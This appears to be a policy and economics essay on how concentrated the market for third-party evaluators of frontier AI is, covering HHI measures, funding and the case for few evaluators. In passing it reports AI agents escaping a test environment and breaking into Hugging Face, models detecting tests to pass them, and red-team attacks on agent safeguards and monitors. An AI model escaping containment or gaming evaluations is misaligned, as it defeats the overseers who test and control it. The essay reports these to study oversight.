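# Market concentration among third-party evaluators of frontier AI: when few evaluators are efficient and when they are dangerous

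## Who evaluates frontier AI systems, and under what terms

Third-party evaluators of frontier AI are outside organisations that test the most capable AI models and review how the models' developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, manage risk. They usually work by agreement with the developer, because the most important models and documents aren't public. At the start of October 2026, no law required developers to give evaluators access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Developers therefore arrange evaluations privately, mostly with what CNBC (2026) called a handful of small groups.

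### What an outsider adds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists three ways outside evaluators can add to the work of a developer's own staff, who know the model best and have the most time with it. They can confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or checking that the tests measure what they are meant to measure. They can apply their own methods, which may reveal failures that the developer's methods miss. They can also provide expertise and additional staff, for instance in classified areas where the developer has neither the data nor the specialists.

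Lending expertise is ordinary contracting, and a developer could buy it from anyone competent. The other two services benefit the public only if the evaluator would report bad news. Independence here means that an evaluator can reach and publish an unwelcome finding without losing something it needs.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so openness alone wouldn't settle whether a developer deserves trust. Anthropic similarly says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls this process of drawing public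 conclusions from private facts "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. Readers can't check the facts and have to trust the evaluators who did, so it matters how many evaluators there are and what each of them stands to lose.

### Four kinds of work

A capability test measures what a model can do, including dangerous things. METR, a nonprofit, publishes a "time horizon" for new models, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders test how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived, whether it could plan laboratory work and how well it could hack. Results are often reported as success rates. When the British and American government institutes ran their first joint test in 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model completed 90%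 of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

Those numbers hold for the test conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure they are informative about other settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

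In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, the evaluator attacks the safeguards, posing as a criminal who wants the model's help or a hacker trying to hijack the model. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new vulnerabilities. The CAISI team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Evaluators can also attack a developer's internal defences. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

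Reviewing a risk report is desk work by comparison. Some developers write reports that use test results and other evidence to argue how much risk their models pose, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For an early review of this kind, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined an Anthropic report that relied heavily on evidence the public saw only in summary, such as internal research tests and a survey of model use inside the company. METR assessed whether the information was adequate to support the claims, but not whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out of the report.

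Shlegeris distinguishes testers, who generate facts, from reviewers, who analyse evidence. He suspects that the two jobs require very different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. If he's right, a simple count of evaluators overstates competition. When five organisations attack safeguards and one reviews safety arguments, there are six evaluators, but the reviewer has no competitors.

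In embedded evaluation, the newest kind, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this should let them watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to employees directly, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports one argument for this approach: some evaluators think a check just before release can't catch behaviour that appears during training or while the developer uses the model internally. Anthropic compares the practice to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is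 that banks don't choose their examiners.

### The evaluators

The main organisations differ a good deal in what they know and in what they are legally.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian nonprofit. It measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks unaided, reviews risk reports, and works with OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic.
- Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. CNBC counts it among the small evaluators, most of which operate as nonprofits.
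- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examines among other things whether developers' own safety evaluations are any good. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models know and can do in biology.
- Irregular is a security company that tests models' hacking abilities. It used to trade as Pattern Labs, and under that name it appears beside METR and Apollo in OpenAI's list of outside testers, given in answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025).
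- Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes.
- Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks for the tasks of particular industries.
- Faculty is the specialist AI business of Accenture, the consulting group. It tests models and safeguards for Anthropic.
- The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI are government bodies; the American one sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both test for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

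Few of these evaluators could replace one another at short notice. For example, a benchmark for legal or financial work can't replace a biologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

### What an evaluator needs, and who can refuse it

Anthropic, writing as a customer, wants an evaluator to have expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. An evaluator supplies its own expertise but needs others to provide money, access to models, confidential information and permission to publish.

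Evaluators can be funded by developers' fees, philanthropic donors, investors or governments, and any of these funders can stop paying. Anthropic itself pays for Faculty's work. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives; it is funded by gifts from individuals and foundations and by public money, including some from the UK institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models, and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing power, incentivize "a cordial relationship" with the companies.

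Developers decide who can test a model before its release and for how long. SecureBio had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but got four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard that puts the usual need at twenty or more. Anyone can test the public version once it is on sale, but by then the developer alone has decided to release it. Government institutes have their own budgets, but they depend on developers for access and testing time before release just as nonprofits do, because their agreements are voluntary.

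Only the developer has the confidential information, which covers training data, internal test results, incident records, and conversations with the people who know what went wrong. Even an embedded evaluator doesn't see everything. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material, and the architecture of its models from METR's team.

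Developers give evaluators access in exchange for some control over what they publish. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may know something alarming and be unable to publish it. The terms vary widely. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, while evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need approval before they publish anything.

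So the developer controls three of the four outright and often supplies the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### How demand rose in 2026

OpenAI has supported outside testing since the launch of GPT-4, but the early arrangements were loose. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes informal trial procedures, some non-public access and donated computing credits, and proposes replacing these with formal commitments.

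Events in the summer of 2026 changed the developers' minds. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate, and METR took no payment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had also acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test at two of its external testing partners.

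On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to embed independent evaluators, with "employee-like access". Six days later Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers published a letter the same day asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent", which they took to rule out other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

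On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a voluntary one-page document in which they agreed, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or to whom they would report.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced the first embedded agreements. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a six-person METR team employee-like access, including desks and company hardware. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their roles. Apollo looks for signs that models covertly subvert their developer's intentions. METR searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour. Transluce checks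 the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which may be the more serious gap.

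### Few evaluators, or many

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which has two advantages. Evaluators who have seen inside several developers should get better at knowing where to look, and a developer that dislikes their findings can't easily replace them with a more lenient evaluator of equal standing. But developers reduce the first advantage by limiting what evaluators see. Anthropic, for example, withholds its model architecture because its evaluators may also work for competitors.

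If METR ran short of money, made a bad mistake or fell out with a developer, the public couldn't easily find a replacement. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the researchers who want common standards for evaluators have suggested that each developer admit several groups on equal terms. Anthropic also expects developers to use several at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. Yet the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Fewer evaluators may be more skilled and harder to play off against each other, but they are also harder to replace. The question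 is when the difficulty of replacing them outweighs those benefits, and whether the answer depends on who pays the evaluators, who picks them and who lets them in.

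## What it means for this market to be concentrated, and how to measure it

A market is concentrated when a few participants account for most of it. In frontier AI evaluation, those participants could be the evaluators, the people who fund them or the developers they serve, and each case brings a different risk.

Provider concentration is how much of the evaluation work a few evaluators do. Where it is high, a developer or government that loses one evaluator has few others to turn to. Client concentration is how much of an evaluator's income or work comes from a few developers. An evaluator with one large client risks losing much of its income or work if it upsets that client. Funder concentration is how much of evaluators' money, apart from fees, comes from a few donors, investors or governments. Where it is high, one funder's change of priorities could reduce several evaluators' funding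 in the same year.

Provider concentration is measured across the whole market, whereas client concentration is measured for each evaluator. A market could therefore have dozens of evaluators that each get all their income from a single developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a small group of frontier companies. That concern is about client concentration, so adding more evaluators wouldn't remove it.

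### The index and its threshold

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. The squares are 900, 900, 400 and 400, so the index is 2,600. The index is near zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

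With N equal firms, each has a share of 100/N per cent, and the index is N × (100/N)², or 10,000/N. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure, so the four-firm market in the department's example is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms.

A simpler measure is the combined share of the largest four firms. This is 100 per cent both in a market of four equal firms and in one where the shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, although the HHI is 2,500 in the first and 7,300 in the second. An earlier edition of the American merger guidelines, in its section *1.5 Concentration and Market Shares*, preferred the HHI partly because it reflects how the top four divide their share and how the rest of the market is divided. The four-firm share is especially unhelpful for evaluators, since it is 100 per cent for any kind of testing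 with four or fewer providers.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, classifies a market as "highly concentrated" if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is above 1,800. Five evaluators with equal market shares would exceed that threshold, with an HHI of 2,000, while six would fall below it, at 1,667. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against state standards. If the state selected five and they made up the whole market, the HHI would be 2,000 if they had equal shares and higher if they didn't.

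The threshold is a policy choice and has changed. It was 2,500 under the 2010 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and a market of five equal firms would have been well below that. The antitrust agencies use the threshold, along with how much a merger raises the index, to decide which mergers to presume illegal. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. In the Minneapolis Fed's *A Widget Example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, two of ten equal widget makers merge and the index rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If two of six equal evaluators merged, it would rise from 1,667 to 2,222, well above the current threshold.

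We can't tell from these measures how concentrated the market must be before evaluators become careless or timid. The agencies chose the 1,800 threshold for ordinary markets, where the usual fear is that buyers will pay more or get less, but a developer buying an evaluation might be happy with a poor one. ProMarket describes market concentration as an indicator of the potential for harm, which seems right here. An index of 2,000 is a reason to look at how evaluators behave, and the threshold is mainly useful as a common reference point.

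The same index can be calculated for an evaluator's clients. An evaluator that earns 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its income from four developers has a client-side index of 4,900 + 225 + 100 + 25, or 5,250, which is close to the 5,000 it would have with two equal clients. The small number of frontier developers also limits how low the index can go. Six companies signed the White House accord, so an evaluator that worked only for them, in equal shares, would have a client-side index of 1,667. It could lower that figure only by finding other customers, such as businesses that buy AI.

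For funders, the index can understate the risk of relying on one donor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack post, estimates that the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has supplied 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate covers the whole field and may not hold for evaluators. But if one donor did give evaluators 40 per cent of their money and hundreds of small donors gave the rest, the index would be barely above 1,600, under the American threshold, and losing that donor would still be a disaster. So it's worth reporting the largest single share next to the index.

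The three kinds of concentration can vary independently, as these invented cases show.

| Arrangement | Provider index | Client index of each evaluator | Funder index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator works equally for ten developers, with equal support from ten donors | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten equal evaluators each work for a different developer, with equal support from ten donors | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
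| Ten equal evaluators each work equally for ten developers, and one foundation supports them all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A regulator who only counted evaluators would worry about the first arrangement but miss the problems with the other two. In the second, each developer has a single evaluator, which works for no other developer. In the third, the foundation could shut down the whole field.

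### Which evaluators belong in the same market

Calculating market shares requires defining the market first. Antitrust agencies do this by grouping products that customers could use in place of one another. The definition matters a great deal for evaluators because so many of them specialise.

Suppose there are four evaluators of equal size, which gives the whole market a concentration index of 2,500. If one tests only for biological risks, another only for hacking, another only for deception and the last only for weaknesses in safeguards, then a developer that needs a biological test has one evaluator to choose from. The index is 10,000 in each of the four areas, so the market-wide figure overstates how much choice developers have.

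OpenAI's four embedded evaluators come close to this example. Apart from some overlap between Apollo and METR, none of them checks another's work.

If the market is defined broadly, however, it looks very unconcentrated. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a British government study from 2024 that found 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the United Kingdom, with over 12,500 employees between them. Of these firms, 84 specialised in AI assurance. If the firms were equal in size, the index would be 19 for all 524 and 119 for the 84 specialists alone.

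But the category covers every kind of assurance for every kind of AI. A firm that checks whether a bank's hiring software is fair can't necessarily tell whether an unreleased model is hiding its abilities. Kalkar and colleagues treat frontier companies, which build general-purpose AI, and the businesses that adopt it as two distinct markets for verification, but would like verification organisations to serve both.

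The 524 firms are better understood as potential entrants, and how many could enter depends on how demanding the work is. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could probably offer less intensive audits to most frontier developers by drawing on existing talent and networks. If every developer asked for the most thorough kind, evaluators couldn't meet the demand immediately. Conventional security auditing, such as testing a company's network for weaknesses, is a mature business, but few firms know how to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or find attacks peculiar to machine learning. So new firms may be able to start offering routine checks fairly easily, while very few could offer the most thorough ones.

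### What to count

In most industries, market share means share of sales. That measure works badly here because evaluators do some of the most important work for free. METR, for example, doesn't charge developers, so its share in an index based on fees would be zero, and the index wouldn't change if METR closed. Accenture's Faculty, which Anthropic pays, would have a substantial share as soon as it sent its first invoice.

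Measuring by fees also hides client concentration. METR's *Featured Research* page lists six partnership projects from October 2025 to August 2026, and four of them concerned Anthropic alone. Counted by projects, Anthropic's share is two-thirds, which by itself contributes over 4,400 points to METR's client-side index. A featured list isn't a complete record, and the projects surely differ in size, but METR would lose a large part of this work if it fell out with Anthropic. A fee-based measure would miss this dependence because METR has no fee income from developers.

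One remedy is to put a price on donated work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also builds AI benchmarks, says on its *Support Us* page that it aims to charge partners at least what industry consultants would. Valuing METR's hours at a similar rate could be one way to count it in the market again. The free use of models that developers give METR also needs a value, and should probably be counted on the client side, because the developers can stop providing it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, since the provider may withdraw them.

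Counting evaluations avoids the problem of prices but treats all evaluations as equal. SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra would count as much as METR's six-person team at Anthropic. An evaluator that ran many quick tests would appear to have a larger market share than one that spent a year on a single developer.

It also isn't obvious who performed a joint evaluation. Adan and colleagues examined three published testing exercises by the international network of government AI institutes and recorded what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but the published record contains no sign that it ever ran a model. Nine institutes joined the 2025 exercise on AI agents, which Singapore and the United Kingdom led. The index for that exercise is 1,111 if all nine count as equal providers and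 5,000 if only the two leaders count.

The right answer lies between the two, since the others contributed real work but the EU's AI Office, for one, ran tests that others had designed. Most of the nine may not have been able to repeat the exercise alone, and that ability matters more than being named on the report when judging how replaceable an evaluator is.

Staff numbers are a reasonable guide to capacity. They are easier to find than fees and include people who work for free or on public salaries. But they can overstate capacity to evaluate, because many evaluators also do other work. METR publishes general research, for example, and Accenture has an enormous consulting business unrelated to frontier safety.

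One could also count findings that changed a release, such as those that led a developer to delay a model or repair a safeguard. This is closest to what the public wants from evaluators, but I doubt anyone could measure it well. Developers would have to disclose which findings influenced them, and they have reasons to credit their own staff instead. The count would also miss deterrence, as when a developer fixes a problem because it knows an evaluator will look for it.

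The index also depends on whether it counts the testing that developers do themselves. Suppose that four developers' own teams each do 17 per cent of all evaluations and one outside evaluator does the remaining 32 per cent. The index is 2,180 with the internal teams included and 10,000 without them. The second figure is the better measure of concentration in independent evaluation, because a developer's own team isn't independent of it and doesn't normally test for rivals. In-house capacity does affect bargaining, however, because a developer that can run a test itself has less need to accept an outsider's terms.

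### What the published figures show

Nobody appears to have published market shares for frontier AI evaluators, for a single year or over time. The closest substitute is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. It links every evaluation cited in the cards to whoever carried it out, and the evaluators to their funders.

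Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The researchers describe the visible third-party layer as thin and find that the same evaluators recur across developers. Some of those evaluators receive money from developers they help evaluate.

The funding included philanthropic, corporate and government money, but it came from a small set of recurring sources. The mapping found that it was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. The comparison with chance matters because a small number of grants can look concentrated even when they are allocated at random. If twenty grants were each equally likely to come from any of ten funders, some funders would happen to make four or five grants and others none, and the index would average 1,450, against 1,000 for a perfectly even split.

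That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a comparison with chance is a weak test because funders don't choose evaluators at random. A foundation worried about engineered viruses will naturally support several groups that test for biological risks, and few foundations are interested in AI evaluation at all. The result is good evidence that funding follows a pattern, but it doesn't establish that the funders have influenced any findings.

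The mapping also depends on what developers and evaluators choose to disclose, as its researchers acknowledge. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing in its reports without naming the testers. The market is more concentrated than the cards suggest if those testers are the familiar ones, and less concentrated if they are small firms that appear nowhere else. Because the mapping counts citations, a developer that releases many models or writes long cards influences the totals more than one that publishes little.

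System cards also miss work published elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of evaluations for bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar matters, drew on 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources. These are counts of documents, so they can't be compared directly with the 519 evaluations. But they are a reminder that outsiders do a good deal of testing on publicly available models, which requires no invitation. The small amount of outside testing that appears in system cards is mostly what developers chose to report.

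Figures on evaluators' staff and funding are somewhat better. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart had substantially less.

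Funding has grown quickly since then. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to CNBC, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR had said in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, so the new commitments would cover fourteen such lines of work for a year. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million in venture capital, The Indian Express reports, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

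These sums suggest that funder concentration may be lower across the field than within most of its organisations. METR relies on gifts and some public money, Irregular on venture capital, and the British institute on its government. A fall in technology shares might deter Irregular's investors without affecting the institute's budget, while a change of government could reduce that budget without deterring the investors. But none of the three could easily switch to another's source of money, since venture capitalists, for example, have no reason to fund a nonprofit that charges nothing.

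The staff figures also give a rough measure of provider concentration. With METR at 50 people, Apollo at 20, Irregular at 45, Vals AI at 30 and the UK institute at 100, the index for these five is about 2,600, well above the American threshold. But the market also includes Transluce, SecureBio, Goodfire, Faculty and CAISI. If each of them had 20 people on frontier evaluation, which is only a guess, the index for all ten would drop to about 1,500, below the threshold. Within a single risk area, the index would be much higher in either case, because most of the ten don't test for the same things.

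## The case for few evaluators: cost, secrecy and reputation

A market may have few evaluators simply because good evaluation is expensive to set up. The argument for keeping the number small has five premises: evaluators have large fixed costs, experts are scarce, each extra evaluator means more people hold secrets, a single evaluator makes results comparable, and a large evaluator has more reputation to lose. All five are at least partly true, but several support a narrower conclusion than that there should be few evaluators.

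### Fixed costs

An evaluator has to pay for test suites, secure facilities and permanent staff before it assesses anything. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the cost of developing a test can depend on how much data it needs and how much it costs to hire experts to gather and analyse that data. A test of whether a model would help a novice to engineer a pathogen might need questions from specialists, classified data and attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

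Test suites also become less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a question distinguishes between the best models only if its difficulty is close to what those models can manage. As models improve, they all get the easy questions right, and evaluators have to write harder ones. Questions also lose their value when they leak into training data. Models exceeded human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its release. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a useful question rises at an increasing rate as models improve. If so, an evaluator's fixed cost recurs and grows.

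Suppose, using invented figures, that each evaluator has a fixed cost (F) of $10 million a year, each assessment costs another $0.5 million (c), and developers need a total of 40 assessments a year (Q). Together, n evaluators spend nF + cQ a year, so the average cost of an assessment is nF/Q + c, which rises with the number of evaluators.

| Evaluators | Average cost with 40 assessments a year | Average cost with 160 assessments a year |
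|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.75m | $0.56m |
| 2 | $1.0m | $0.63m |
| 4 | $1.5m | $0.75m |
| 8 | $2.5m | $1.0m |

With 40 assessments, each additional evaluator raises the cost per assessment by $250,000. If a new law raised the number of assessments to 160, eight evaluators would cost as much per assessment as two do with 40. If the payer will spend at most P per assessment, the market can sustain (P − c)Q/F evaluators. When P is $1.0 million, it can sustain two evaluators with 40 assessments and eight with 160.

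Growth in mandated audits therefore lets the market sustain more evaluators only if it outpaces growth in fixed costs. If F also quadrupled, to $40 million, the market would still sustain only two evaluators.

One objection is that evaluators don't all need the same facilities. A group that tests biological knowledge doesn't need a simulated computer network to attack, so adding a specialist in hacking duplicates very little. The formula also includes what extra evaluators cost but not the value of anything they find. Going from two evaluators to eight would cost $60 million a year in this example, less than the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026. That could be cheap if the extra six found one serious danger the first two missed.

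### Scarce experts

Spending more can't immediately increase the number of people who can write the hardest tests. Esposito and Zhang document a pay premium for evaluation work that requires a lot of judgement and is hard to reduce to rules. Their data on over a thousand professionals come from micro1, which supplies such experts, so the figures aren't neutral evidence of scarcity. But a shortage is easy to believe. If ten people in the world could judge a model's advice on a particular pathogen, dividing them among five evaluators would leave two at each, perhaps too few to check one another's work.

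However, experts can work for more than one evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators without enough expertise of their own should subcontract or form consortia. Government institutes can also hire outside specialists to develop tests jointly. Thurnherr and colleagues list this as one of four possible arrangements and say its main drawback is the extra coordination. They add that public and private organisations can build expertise over time if they have the money. The scarcity of experts is therefore a better argument for starting with few evaluators than for keeping the number low. Relying on a single evaluator also leaves experts who think it is too timid with nowhere else to do the work.

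### Secrets

Secrecy favours having few evaluators because each one adds people who could leak or lose a developer's confidential information. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each evaluator has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in any year and that leaks are independent. A developer's yearly chance of at least one serious leak is then about 4 per cent with two evaluators and about 15 per cent with eight.

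But this risk depends on how many evaluators each developer admits, which can be fewer than the market has. If eight developers each used a different evaluator, each would share its secrets with one outsider, just as it would if all eight used the same one. The shared evaluator would also be a more attractive target, because one break-in could expose all eight. Some developers, such as Anthropic, also worry about sharing evaluators with rivals. So secrecy can favour several evaluators with one client each, although each evaluator would depend heavily on its client.

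Developers can also limit what an evaluator takes away. Thurnherr and colleagues mention research APIs, which are controlled connections for running experiments on a model, and on-site work on the developer's servers. Both let more outsiders develop tests without giving them a copy of the model. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues propose showing it on site to only part of the evaluator's team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. These precautions reduce the risk, but people can still remember what they saw.

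Classified information is harder to share. Some private staff can get security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues say the private sector can't develop tests from the most sensitive national-security material. They also warn against exaggerating the problem, because much biological testing needs no clearance. An evaluator can learn a lot by measuring how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting.

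Where secrecy requires a single evaluator, it could be a public body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found that public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and the potential harm was severe or uncertain. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors. The comparison doesn't measure how well any of them do the work, so it can't prove that public inspection is safer. But it shows that governments have often dealt with secrecy by inspecting for themselves, which avoids a private monopoly.

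### Comparable results

Two evaluators can give the same model different scores because they phrase their instructions differently, supply different tools or allow different numbers of attempts. A regulator comparing developers would want to know that a difference in scores came from the models. If one evaluator tests all the models, it can use the same methods for each.

Even a single evaluator can't keep everything constant across models. Thurnherr and colleagues note that drawing out a model's full abilities sometimes takes repeated attempts designed for that model. Using identical instructions for every model may underestimate some of them, while adapting the instructions makes each score depend partly on how skilfully the evaluator adapted them.

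Comparable scores can also be wrong by the same amount. Esposito and Zhang treat a score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. If an evaluator's methods understate every model's hacking ability equally, it will rank the models correctly and still miss that all of them are dangerous. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know how dangerous the model is, and a second evaluator with different methods could reveal the error.

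Common procedures offer much of the same benefit. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to follow a standard process and report structure but remain free to choose specific methods. Evaluators could run the same few tests on every model for comparison and then investigate each model in their own way.

### Reputation and the refusal of bribes

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more to lose from being caught doing poor work. Strausz (2005), in *Honest certification and the threat of capture*, developed a related idea and used it to show that a market may support only one honest certifier. In his model, a new producer arrives in every period with one product, whose quality lies between 0 and 1. The producer knows the quality, but buyers don't. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth, so without a certifier every product sells for the average,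 0.5.

An honest certifier inspects the product at a cost c, publishes its exact quality and charges a fee p. But the certifier could also skip the inspection and sell a perfect score for a bribe. Buyers discover the real quality when they use the product, and after one false certificate they never trust that certifier again. It will therefore refuse the bribe only if its future honest profits are worth at least as much:

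λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

The left side is the largest bribe a producer would pay. A product with a perfect score sells for 1 and an uncertified one for p, so a false certificate is worth 1 − p. The factor λ is the share of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier. It is below 1 if the producer has to disguise the bribe, for example as a consulting contract. On the right side, 1 − 2p is the proportion of producers who pay for honest certification, and p − c is the profit on each. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received next period, so δ/(1 − δ) is the value today of a dollar received in every future period.

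If the fee is 0.25, inspection costs nothing, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the bribe is worth 0.375 to the certifier. Honest work earns 0.125 per period, and future work is worth 0.5 in total, so a sole certifier refuses the bribe. If two certifiers share the work equally, future work is worth only 0.25 to each, but the bribe is still worth 0.375, so either would take it. With these numbers, no fee would keep both honest.

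A market is a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. The cause is usually a large fixed cost. Strausz's model has no fixed costs, but honest certification is still a natural monopoly because dividing the work among certifiers also divides the future profits that keep them honest. Price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest level at which buyers still trust the result, and at that fee a certifier earns enough to stay honest only if it has the whole market. Sometimes honesty requires a fee even higher than the one that would maximise a monopolist's ordinary profits. A higher fee leaves some better products uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified products and makes a false certificate less valuable.

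Outside certifiers have an advantage over producers who vouch for themselves for the same reason. A certifier that takes a bribe from one producer risks losing future business from many, while a producer that lies risks only its own future sales.

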